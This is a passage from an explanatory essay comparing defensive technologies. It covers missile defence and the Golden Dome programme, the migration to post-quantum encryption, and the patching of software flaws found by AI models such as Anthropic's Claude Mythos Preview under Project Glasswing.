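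The Missile Defense Agency disputed the first edition of the physicists' study, as reported in Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). The Pentagon's testing office also views the system more favourably than the physicists do, holding that it has demonstrated that it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The physicists accept that it may provide some capability against such an attack. They disagree with the agency mainly over whether a North Korean attack would be that limited. American intelligence agencies judged in 1999 that new missile states would probably have their own countermeasures, including simple balloons, by the time they flight-tested intercontinental missiles, and North Korea has since tested several.

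Each Next Generation Interceptor, the planned replacement, will carry several kill vehicles and cost more than half a billion dollars. The extra kill vehicles let it attack more objects but do not help it tell a warhead from a balloon. *Missile Defense* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Missile Defense Agency was testing the new interceptor with simulations that did not fully represent how it would be used.

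### Four interceptors for each warhead

Missile defence is demanding even without decoys. Suppose each interceptor hits half the time, a little worse than the test record, and defenders fire four at each warhead. All four miss with a probability of 0.5⁴, so 6.25% of warheads get through. The chance of stopping all *n* warheads in an attack is 0.9375ⁿ.

| Warheads in the attack | Chance of stopping all of them | Average number that get through |
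|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 52% | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.16% | 6 |

A shield that stops about 94% of nuclear warheads would let through about six of every 100, and six explosions over cities could kill millions of people. The same interception rate would be a great success against most other weapons.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that each shot's chance of hitting does not depend on whether the others hit. All four may fail for the same reason, such as a faulty part or a decoy that fools every kill vehicle. If all four always hit or missed together, firing four would be no better than firing one, and half the warheads would get through. In 2017 Saudi forces fired five Patriot interceptors at a missile heading for Riyadh airport, and its warhead flew over all of them. If each had an independent 50% chance of hitting, all five would miss only about 3% of the time.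 The five misses therefore suggest a shared cause, though one incident cannot prove it.

The example also assumes that defenders can tell warheads from decoys. If they must fire four interceptors at every object that could be a warhead, the present stock of 44 is enough for 11 objects. A missile carrying one warhead and ten convincing balloon decoys would use up all 44 interceptors.

### Golden Dome

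In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger shield, later named Golden Dome, against missiles of every kind from any adversary. Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that he first put the price at $175 billion and expected the system to be "fully operational before the end of my term", which ends in January 2029.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system broadly matching the order would cost about $1.2 trillion to build and run for 20 years. Interceptors in space account for about 60% of the total. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the budget office assumes 7,800 space interceptors, enough to engage ten missiles at once. Each would last about five years before air resistance brought it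 down, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000. Cheaper rockets would save little, because launches make up less than 5% of the cost of this part of the system. The budget office writes that the result "would not be an impenetrable shield", and that Russia or China could overwhelm it with the missiles they already have.

On these figures, the space-based layer fails Nitze's second condition. Stopping ten missiles requires 7,800 interceptors. If that number grows in proportion to the attack, as it does in the physicists' estimates, each extra missile would require another 780. At the budget office's average of $22 million each, those would cost about $17 billion, far more than any missile, and the United States would have to replace them every five years or so. The ground-based system also fails this condition when the attacker uses decoys, since four interceptors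 cost $280 million and a balloon costs almost nothing. Neither layer clearly meets the condition of survivability. The ground-based system relies on a few large radars that an enemy could attack, and Russian analysts already recommend anti-satellite weapons as a response to Golden Dome.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts its cost at $185 billion over about ten years and says that the budget office has priced something he is not building. The budget office agrees that its system is hypothetical, because the Pentagon has not published a design. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has also refused the office's requests for briefings. The two figures cover different systems and periods, so they do not contradict each other. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants More Insight into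 Golden Dome Budget* quotes a January 2026 report in which the congressional committees that fund the programme complained that they lacked the information to oversee it.

The plan Guetlein outlined in September 2026 is narrower than the president's order. The first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing systems to protect against a limited attack by a "rogue" state or a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The second, due by 2035, would add technologies that are not ready yet, such as directed-energy weapons. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version could be largely the present ground-based system, plus some shorter-range batteries and extra protection for Washington and the nuclear command.

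Space interceptors may never go into production. Twelve contractors passed a first round of ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. But Axios' *The ups and downs of Trump's Golden Dome gambit* (2026) reports that Guetlein told Congress the Pentagon would not produce them unless they were "affordable and scalable". Funding is also uncertain. Congress had provided about $22.9 billion by April 2026, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*, and most of the next $18 billion depends on a budget bill that the Senate majority leader considered unlikely to pass. Other parts of the network also carry technical risks. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) urged the agency building new missile-tracking satellites to be more realistic and open about the risks to delivery.

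### How a shield can make an attack more likely

A defence against nuclear missiles adds risk in two main ways. Rivals may build more weapons to get past it, and in a crisis each side may have more reason to strike first.

The second danger can exist even if the shield is too weak to stop a full attack. Suppose, using the illustrative figures above, that a country has 100 warheads and its rival has the shield. If the country fires first, the shield has almost no chance of stopping all 100. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 90 of them, only ten remain for retaliation, and the shield has a 52% chance of stopping them all. The remaining 48% chance of losing at least one city should still deter almost any government. But the country can't be sure it will deter its rival, so it may build more warheads or prepare to launch them at the first warning, in which case a false alarm could start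 a war.

The American Physical Society's study projected that the United States would have far more ground-based and ship-based interceptors in total than China would have missiles likely to survive an American first strike. Chinese planners also have to look ahead, because major weapons take a decade or more to develop and stay in service for at least another decade. They therefore tend to assume that the interceptors will work better than they do now. The study notes that a nuclear shield protects decisively only when it is almost perfect, but rivals respond at once, so the added risk can come decades before the benefit.

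Boost-phase interceptors would create a further risk because they would have to fire almost automatically, so a false alarm could launch them. Missiles launched from many places in North Korea would be over China when the interceptors reached them. American interceptors fired by mistake would therefore fly over China, and parts of them would fall there or in Russia.

In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China called the American plans "deeply destabilizing", as Liang (2025) reports in *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*. They argued that the United States could use long-range weapons for a first strike and then rely on the shield to stop a weakened retaliation. In 2018 President Putin had already announced new weapons to get past American defences, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile.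 Neither travels through space, where the ground-based interceptors operate. China has tested a glide vehicle that travels part of the way in orbit and has apparently built hundreds of new missile silos.

It is harder to show that missile defence caused this build-up. *Defending America* (Trachtenberg, 2025) points out that American policy changed little after 2002 and that the Obama administration deliberately avoided defences against Russia and China. The American and Soviet arsenals had kept growing for years while the treaty limited defences. The Congressional Research Service records that the United States and Russia agreed to cut their strategic forces further in the same year that the United States left the treaty.

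The evidence of a link is stronger for Russia than for China. *Golden Dome for America*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that Putin privately promised special countermeasures in 2000 and that Russia has worked on them since the early 2000s. For China, it predicts that Golden Dome will serve to vindicate a build-up that was already under way. China's missile silos came to light in 2021, four years before Golden Dome existed, so the programme cannot have caused them. Earlier American defences may have contributed, along with China's wider rivalry with the United States. In 2019 James Miller, a former Pentagon official, warned that adding ship-based interceptors to the national shield would lead China to expand its arsenal substantially. China did expand its arsenal afterwards, but the timing does not establish the cause.

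The CSIS paper also argues that the programme may influence Russian and Chinese forces before anyone knows what it will contain, and even if a later president cancels it. If this is right, the United States could face the added risk that a shield brings without ever having one.

### The case for a partial shield

Supporters answer that a shield would be worth having even if it could not stop a full Russian attack, because it could stop one missile launched by accident or a few from a country with a small arsenal. In the illustrative example, the chance of success against a single warhead is 94%. A small attacker may also decide not to fire if it expects most of its missiles to fail, and a president who expects to stop them may be harder to blackmail. An interception in November 2020 gave some support to these hopes. The ship-based system destroyed a target with the range of an intercontinental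 missile, though under highly favourable conditions.

This argument is convincing for simple missiles, but a Russian missile launched by accident would presumably carry the same decoys as one launched on purpose. The effect on rivals also depends on whether they believe the shield will remain limited. In 2016 Congress removed the word "limited" from its description of the threat the programme should address, and Golden Dome's founding order names attacks by major powers. Supporters of the larger programme reply that restraint has brought little in return. CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* calls the shield a reasonable response to Russia and China and says there is "no sign they seek balance".

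The best evidence for missile defence comes from shorter-range attacks with conventional explosives. On 13 April 2024, Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, along with drones and cruise missiles. About half of the ballistic missiles failed on their own. Israel and the United States probably intercepted 60% to 80% of the remaining 60 or so, and about ten warheads struck their targets, causing little damage. Against conventional warheads, every interception can save lives, and a defence that stops two missiles in three prevents most of the damage. But if even one of those ten warheads had been a nuclear weapon aimed at a city, the result would have been catastrophic.

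Iran had also given advance warning, so five countries had time to prepare. The missiles flew about 1,000 km, at less than half the speed of an intercontinental warhead, and several of Israel's systems work inside the atmosphere, where light decoys are useless. For such reasons, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* argues that regional successes are not evidence that the American programme will work. One of its researchers, Laura Grego, co-chaired the American Physical Society's study, so the two assessments are not fully independent. Early reports of success can also be wrong. During the 1991 Gulf War the Patriot system appeared to be stopping Iraqi Scud missiles, but congressional investigators later found little evidence that it had hit more than a few.

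Nitze's second condition still applies to regional defence, because a defender who stops most of the missiles can run out of interceptors or money before the attacker runs out of weapons. Guetlein told senators in April 2026 that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper weapons cannot work over the long term.

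## Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

People began building a replacement for today's public-key encryption well before the danger existed, whereas missile defence has been late for almost seventy years. A large enough quantum computer could read much of the world's confidential traffic and forge the signatures that protect software updates. Nobody has one yet, and according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), the largest number that a quantum computer has factored without cheating is 15. But new "post-quantum" encryption, designed to resist such a machine, is already in wide use. This is differential technology development in practice, because the protection is supposed to come before the threat.

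### What a quantum computer would break

Public-key encryption lets two parties who have never met agree on a secret over a line that anyone can tap. In the simplest version, a shop's website publishes a public key that anyone can use to lock a message and keeps secret a private key that unlocks it. The two keys are mathematically linked, so the shop is safe only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one. In RSA, one of the oldest methods, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. Multiplying the primes is easy, but an ordinary computer would need thousands of years to recover them from the product. Digital signatures rely on similar mathematics. A phone uses them to check that an update came from its manufacturer.

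In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could find the primes quickly. His algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, start with 2 and keep doubling, noting only the remainder after dividing by 15. The remainders run 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, so the pattern repeats every four steps. This means that 2⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. It also equals (2² − 1) × (2² + 1), or 3 × 5, which gives the two primes. (Some starting numbers fail, in which case one tries another.)

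For a number of the size used in RSA, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to step through. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1, so it can work on a combination of very many steps at once. Measuring the qubits immediately would give only one random step. Shor's algorithm first makes the possibilities interfere, like overlapping waves, so that most of the useless answers cancel out and the measurement reveals the length of the pattern. A variant of the algorithm breaks elliptic-curve encryption, which secure websites and cryptocurrencies rely on. Symmetric ciphers, in which both parties already share one key, are much safer because the known quantum attacks on them are far weaker.

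Websites usually combine the two, using public-key methods to agree on a key and a symmetric cipher for the message. Somebody who records the whole exchange today can recover the key years later with a quantum computer and then read the message. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, as saying that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. Nobody can forge a signature in advance, so there is more time to replace signatures.

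### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, turned the problem into a simple test. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to migrate to new encryption, and *z* the number of years until a machine exists that can break the old encryption. The data are exposed if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital must keep each record secret for ten years and needs eight years to replace its encryption, and that a quantum computer able to break its current encryption is twelve years away. Ten plus eight is 18, six more than 12, so there are six years of exposure. The hospital sends its last badly protected record in year 8 and should keep it secret until year 18, but an attacker can read it from year 12. Records from the first two years are safe because their ten years will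 be over by then.

This hospital's patient records are exposed even though it finishes migrating four years before the machine arrives, which would leave no exposure gap by the measure used for other dangers. A defence against recorded traffic has to be in place as many years before the machine arrives as the secrets have to last, so the hospital would need to finish within two years to avoid any exposure. For most signatures *x* is zero, and the same eight-year migration would leave four years to spare.

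### From a call for proposals to a default setting

In 2016 NIST, the US standards body, asked cryptographers for methods that would resist quantum computers. It accepted 69 proposals, which researchers spent years trying to break. FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks* reports that NIST selected four methods in 2022 and published its first three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA is for signatures. A second signature method, SLH-DSA, uses different mathematics and serves as a fallback.

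ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy in two dimensions but, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions, even for a quantum computer.

Governments have since set deadlines. According to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), the most sensitive US federal systems must use quantum-resistant key agreement by the end of 2030 and quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. The target for the remaining federal systems is 2035, after which NIST's standards will no longer allow the old methods. Mondaq's *Preparing For Post-quantum Encryption* reports that the EU's roadmap also gives critical infrastructure until 2030, while Britain wants large organisations to have at least an initial plan by 2028. NIST says earlier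 changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years. If the United States meets its 2035 target, this one will have taken 19 years from the call for proposals.

Post-quantum encryption has spread quickly where a few companies could adopt it for everyone. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in October 2025 that it protected more than half of the human traffic on its network. By December 2026 the share was 73%, according to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI and quantum* (2026). Most of these users didn't have to do anything, because browser makers and network companies changed the default settings.

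However, the 73% covers only the connection between browsers and Cloudflare. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* reports that only 18% of origin servers, the machines that run the websites, support the new methods, so a message can travel safely to Cloudflare and then continue to the website under the old encryption. The 73% also leaves out the certificates that prove a website's identity, which still use old signatures. Cloudflare (2026) has brought its own deadline for completing the change forward from 2029 to 2027.

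### A smaller machine, and perhaps a sooner one

Real qubits make so many errors that engineers must combine many of them into one reliable "logical" qubit. Estimates of the machine needed to break RSA encryption therefore depend heavily on how efficiently engineers can correct errors. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking an RSA key of the usual size would take 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) reduced this to under a million, though the machine would need up to a week instead of eight hours. The 2025 design uses about 1,400 logical qubits and 6.5 billion of the most resource-intensive operations. Both papers assume the same hardware error rate, one in a thousand, so the improvement comes entirely from better methods.

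Later estimates are lower still. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) cites one paper claiming that 100,000 physical qubits would be enough to break RSA and another claiming that Shor's algorithm could run on as few as 10,000 qubits made from atoms. These designs assume different hardware and error correction, so the figures don't form a single trend. For example, machines made from atoms usually work much more slowly than the superconducting ones in Gidney's papers.

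Elliptic-curve keys may be the first keys that quantum computers can break. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) calculates that fewer than half a million physical qubits could break one, compared with about 9 million in an earlier design for different hardware. Researchers are still reducing the computation required. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites a 2023 design that needs 50 million resource-intensive operations and a 2026 design that needs 25 to 28 million.

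Nobody has yet built a machine with even 10,000 qubits that can run such a long calculation reliably, so the lower qubit requirement does not directly give a date. The National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* reports that Google and some others think a code-breaking machine could exist as early as 2029, while many experts expect it in the 2030s. Mondaq's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives a range of five to twenty years. Waiting for clearer signs would be risky. Cloudflare writes that even conservative estimates put the code-breaking machine less than three years after quantum computers first beat ordinary ones at factoring, and migrating to new encryption takes much longer than that.

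The table applies Mosca's inequality to data that must stay secret for ten years. The example arrival dates cover most of these forecasts, and each entry is the number of years in which an attacker could read data that should still be secret.

| Machine exists at the end of | Migration complete at the end of 2030 | Migration complete at the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10 years | 15 years |
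| 2035 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 2045 | None | None |

The old 2035 target was adequate for ten-year secrets only if a quantum computer able to break current encryption was about twenty years away. The newer estimates make that harder to assume, which is a good reason for the earlier deadlines. But faster migration cannot protect traffic that attackers have already recorded. Even if everyone had changed their encryption at the end of 2026, such a computer arriving at the end of 2030 would still expose ten-year secrets recorded just before the change for the last six years they needed protection.

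In December 2026 it also became less certain that an attacker would need a quantum computer. On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their migration because discoveries by AI companies posed "a significant threat" to encryption. The NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement the same day that the discoveries affected some encryption currently in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". According to the Korea Times, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that companies had been briefed on information that could not yet be made public. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Without the details, outsiders can't tell how far the discoveries should reduce *z*, but they have no reason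 to increase it.

### When the new encryption is weaker than the old

The main added risk is that people may replace encryption that works today with encryption that does not. RSA has withstood ordinary computers since the 1970s. If a new method turned out to have a flaw that ordinary computers could exploit, early adopters would be worse off than people who had waited.

SIKE, a method for agreeing on encryption keys, had survived several years of public review when NIST kept it as a candidate for a later standard in July 2022. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the Belgian university KU Leuven broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary computer, using a theorem from pure mathematics published in 1997. The public contest exposed the flaw before NIST made SIKE a standard or any government required people to use it. But the case also shows that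 experts can study a method for years and miss a fatal flaw.

AI systems may now find such flaws faster. HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that the AI company's model Claude Mythos Preview improved the best known attack on HAWK in 60 hours of work. According to The Hacker News (2026), the estimated work needed to break the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but its designers withdrew HAWK.

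On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers reviewed the attack. They found that at the key sizes people use, it needs far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. It does better only with much larger keys. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) says that the attack would take longer than the life of the galaxy.

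Anthropic nevertheless said it had less long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, whose regular patterns make ML-KEM and ML-DSA efficient. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* adds that three other papers in the release raised Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices. The reviewers expect researchers to improve the attack soon. These doubts about structured lattices are a poor reason to stay with RSA. Daniele Micciancio, a cryptographer at the University of California, San Diego, says in The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* that breaking RSA would take far fewer quantum resources.

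Encryption based on sound mathematics can still fail because of flaws in the software. In 2023, researchers found that the running time of some programs for Kyber, the method that became ML-KEM, varied slightly with the secret key, so an attacker could recover the key by timing them carefully. *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (2026) examines failures in software for the method that became ML-DSA and questions whether programming has improved enough to prevent more. Deadlines add to this risk because programmers are rushing to write a lot of new code. Most organisations are also slow to install fixes, as they are with ordinary software.

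Research into attacks also creates dangerous knowledge. CBS News warns that thieves might steal code-breaking methods from the AI companies that discover them. Avoiding this research would be worse, because a rival who found a flaw in secret could exploit it for years. In other respects this defence adds less risk than most. Researchers can test the new encryption without building a quantum computer, and protecting a country's messages does not weaken anyone's ability to retaliate, whereas a missile shield might.

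### Two locks on one door

A hybrid scheme combines an old method and a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* reports that NIST permits hybrids and compares them to two padlocks on one door. For key agreement, two computers typically run both an elliptic-curve method and ML-KEM, then mix the two results into a single key, which an attacker who knows only one result cannot work out.

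Suppose, with invented numbers, that over the next ten years there is a 30% chance that someone builds a quantum computer that can break the old encryption method and a 5% chance that someone finds a practical attack on the new one. A hybrid uses both methods, so breaking it would require both events. If they are independent, the probability of that is 0.30 × 0.05, or 1.5%. But the two methods might fail together, because a flaw in the program that runs them could expose everything, and an AI system that is very good at mathematics might weaken both.

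A hybrid can protect traffic even if one of its methods is broken. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web connections, combined with an elliptic-curve method. When researchers broke SIKE three years later, the recorded traffic was still as hard for an ordinary computer to read as if it had been protected by the elliptic-curve method alone.

Critics object to the complexity of hybrids, which need more code and slightly larger messages. Removing the old half will eventually require a second migration, and that half will protect nothing once quantum computers can break it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has raised such concerns, and the NSA does not require hybrids in national security systems. But the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein asks on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) why anyone would throw away a "broadly deployed low-cost mitigation" while the new software is still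 likely to contain bugs. The panel that reviewed Anthropic's attack also recommends hybrids.

The case for hybrids is strong for key agreement. Elliptic-curve software is already installed almost everywhere and adds little overhead, while a failure would be irreversible because attackers could read everything they had recorded. The case is weaker for signatures, because users can often stop accepting a broken method and install another, and two signatures take up more room than one. A second signature may still be worthwhile for devices that cannot change their signature method.

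### Why an early start was possible

Joy assumed that defenders would not have enough time. Cryptographers had unusually long to prepare because Shor's algorithm showed precisely which encryption methods would fail, and why, decades before anyone could build a quantum computer capable of breaking them. By contrast, Drexler's active shield would have to recognise replicators that nobody had designed yet.

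It was also clear that defenders needed to base encryption on a different mathematical problem, and they could put the new method into existing browsers and servers. NIST then gave researchers common targets to attack and companies common standards to adopt. Without those standards, a browser and a server might not have been able to communicate. Encryption is also easy to distribute because algorithms and code are so easy to copy. Sandberg notes that American attempts to restrict the export of strong encryption in the 1990s largely failed for this reason.

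These advantages are weaker against flaws that nobody has predicted. For such flaws, several security companies and the panel that reviewed Anthropic's attack now favour "crypto-agility", which means building systems so that engineers can replace one encryption method with another without rebuilding everything around it. This makes encryption an adaptive response, and it would help as much against an attack on RSA by an ordinary computer as against a new attack on lattice-based encryption.

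### Systems that will still be late

Organisations that do not know where they use encryption will have trouble replacing it. The Vanguard USA cites an October 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office that federal agencies had not prepared adequately and, for example, had not fully identified their vulnerable systems. Most organisations also lack a dedicated budget for the change, although The Korea Times quotes an estimate that the whole change would cost 2.5% to 5% of one year's IT spending, spread over several years. Tom's Hardware names aviation, healthcare and industrial control as slow to change. Companies that upgrade in time may still depend on suppliers that have not upgraded.

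Cryptocurrencies pose a different problem because no single authority can change a default setting. Bitcoin's users would have to agree on a new signature method and then move their coins to new addresses. Users who have lost their keys could not move their coins. An attacker with a fast quantum computer could also work out a payer's private key and redirect the payment before the network confirms it.

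Preuß Mattsson warns in *Thoughts about Cloudflare's "State of the post-quantum internet in 2025"* that the new methods, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are too large for some very limited radio devices. If regulators ban the old methods before a smaller replacement exists, he expects manufacturers to rely more on keys shared by a whole group of devices. Anyone who extracted the key from one device could then listen to all the others, so the ban would reduce security.

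The longest delays will probably be in equipment with encryption built into the hardware. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the NSA's warning that the signatures protecting a device's basic software may be difficult to update during its lifetime, so buyers who choose the wrong equipment now may have to replace it later at great cost. New American national security systems must therefore use quantum-resistant methods from January 2027. For older equipment that operators cannot fix immediately, the NSA recommends isolation and monitoring. Isolation may be practical for a controller inside a factory, but not for a satellite, which needs its radio link to operate.

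## Finding and fixing software flaws

Cryptographers could start early because they knew which encryption methods a quantum computer would break. Developers rarely get such warning of a flaw in ordinary software. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets outsiders do something its owner never intended, such as reading private records. It can go unnoticed for years. If the person who finds it tells the developers, they can write a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw, which users then have to install. Defenders go through this process thousands of times a year, so the exposure gap is much easier to measure here than for missiles or replicators.

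### One flaw in Ghost

More than 100,000 websites use Ghost, a free program for publishing blogs and newsletters. On 15 February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, using the company's AI model Claude, found a flaw that let anyone read a Ghost site's database. According to the timeline in Anthropic's *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost*, he reported it to Ghost's developers the same day. They released a patch on 16 February.

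Telling only the developers at first gives them time to write a patch before attackers learn of the flaw. Ghost's developers needed one day to write theirs. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

The site owners were much slower. The flaw became public on 19 February, but Qianxin XLab's *Ghost CMS Mass Compromised via CVE-2026-26980, Now Fueling ClickFix Attacks* reports that many users did not update in time. The Hacker News (2026) dates the first detected attacks to 7 May, 80 days after the patch. SecurityWeek's *Ghost CMS Vulnerability Exploited to Hack Over 700 Websites* names Harvard, Oxford and the search engine DuckDuckGo among the victims, though nearly half of the hacked sites were personal blogs and other independent sites. Qianxin, the Chinese security company that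 discovered the attacks, warned many owners, but the vast majority did not reply.

The attackers may have started preparing long before May. One of the files they used has a creation date of 16 February, the day the patch was released. The date could have been faked, but it is plausible because patches are known to reveal flaws. Anyone who compares the old and new versions of a program can see which lines changed, and so where the flaw was. Ghost's code is public, which makes the comparison easier. Releasing a patch can therefore increase the danger for people who haven't installed it.

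More attackers also start exploiting some flaws after a patch is released, even when others already knew about them. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that at least two groups exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before Microsoft released a patch, and three more groups began afterwards. Developers can't keep patches secret, because users need them. Some release a patch without a public notice, but this gives users less reason to install it quickly, and attackers can still compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

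### How fast each side moves

Google's security researchers measure how long after a patch attackers first exploit a flaw. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day by 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates it at −7 days, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch.

The average can be −7 days even if most attacks come after the patch. If attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the average is (9 × 3 − 97) ÷ 10 = −7 days. The average also covers only exploited flaws, and attackers ignore most flaws. In Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, a security company's summary of its own data, the share exploited in 2025 was 0.8%, up from less than 0.1% in 2022.

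The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Rapid7 reports that the median time for a flaw to reach this list fell from 8.5 days to 5. The mean, which is more sensitive to a few extreme cases, fell from 61 days to 28.5.

Defenders have become slower to repair flaws. The best data come from the annual breach report by the telecoms company Verizon. Abbasi (2026) says in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that his company, Qualys, contributed an analysis of more than a billion repair records. CyberScoop reports that over 13,000 organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time for a full repair rose from 32 days to 43.

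One reason is the workload. CIS's *Security Stagflation* notes that the median organisation had roughly 50% more critical flaws to deal with than a year earlier. According to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026), exploited flaws now account for 31% of the incidents Verizon analysed, compared with 13% for stolen passwords. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers blame slow patching more than attackers' use of AI.

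The 5 days and the 43 days start from different events, so the difference between them is not an exact gap. But they suggest that organisations often stay exposed for weeks after attacks begin. Faster patching would shorten that exposure, but it cannot stop attacks that begin before a patch exists.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, is an example of differential technology development because it was meant to let defenders repair important software before attackers had similar models. In the first month these partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Mozilla, which Anthropic lists among the model's outside testers, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten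 times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Companies build these programs into their own products, but volunteers often maintain them. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and Anthropic's own update, and the November figures from Anthropic (2026).

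| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patches Anthropic knows of | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

The 6% in May was low partly because of timing. Suppose Anthropic reported ten flaws a day and maintainers fixed every one after exactly 60 days. The share patched would be zero after 30 days, a third after 90 days and 80% after 300 days, even though the maintainers worked at the same speed throughout. In May most reports were still inside the 90-day period, and Anthropic expected many more patches soon.

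That explanation is weaker for November. The first 1,596 reports were all made by 22 May, at least 164 days earlier. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws in those reports, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them. The true share could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic misses some patches released without a notice and has since removed many duplicate reports from its totals.

However, not every report needs a patch. By November Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for this. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. They found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were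 of low severity.

The ratio can also make users look safer than they are. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, even if nobody has installed it, so the Ghost flaw counted as patched throughout the attacks in May.

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* compares the 97 patches with the ten thousand flaws, but these figures cover different software. The ten thousand flaws were in the partners' products, while the 97 patches were for open-source projects that Anthropic itself had searched.

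### Doubts about the data

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the American security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it odd that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He wrote on 8 June that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic had released too few details for anyone to check its claims. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

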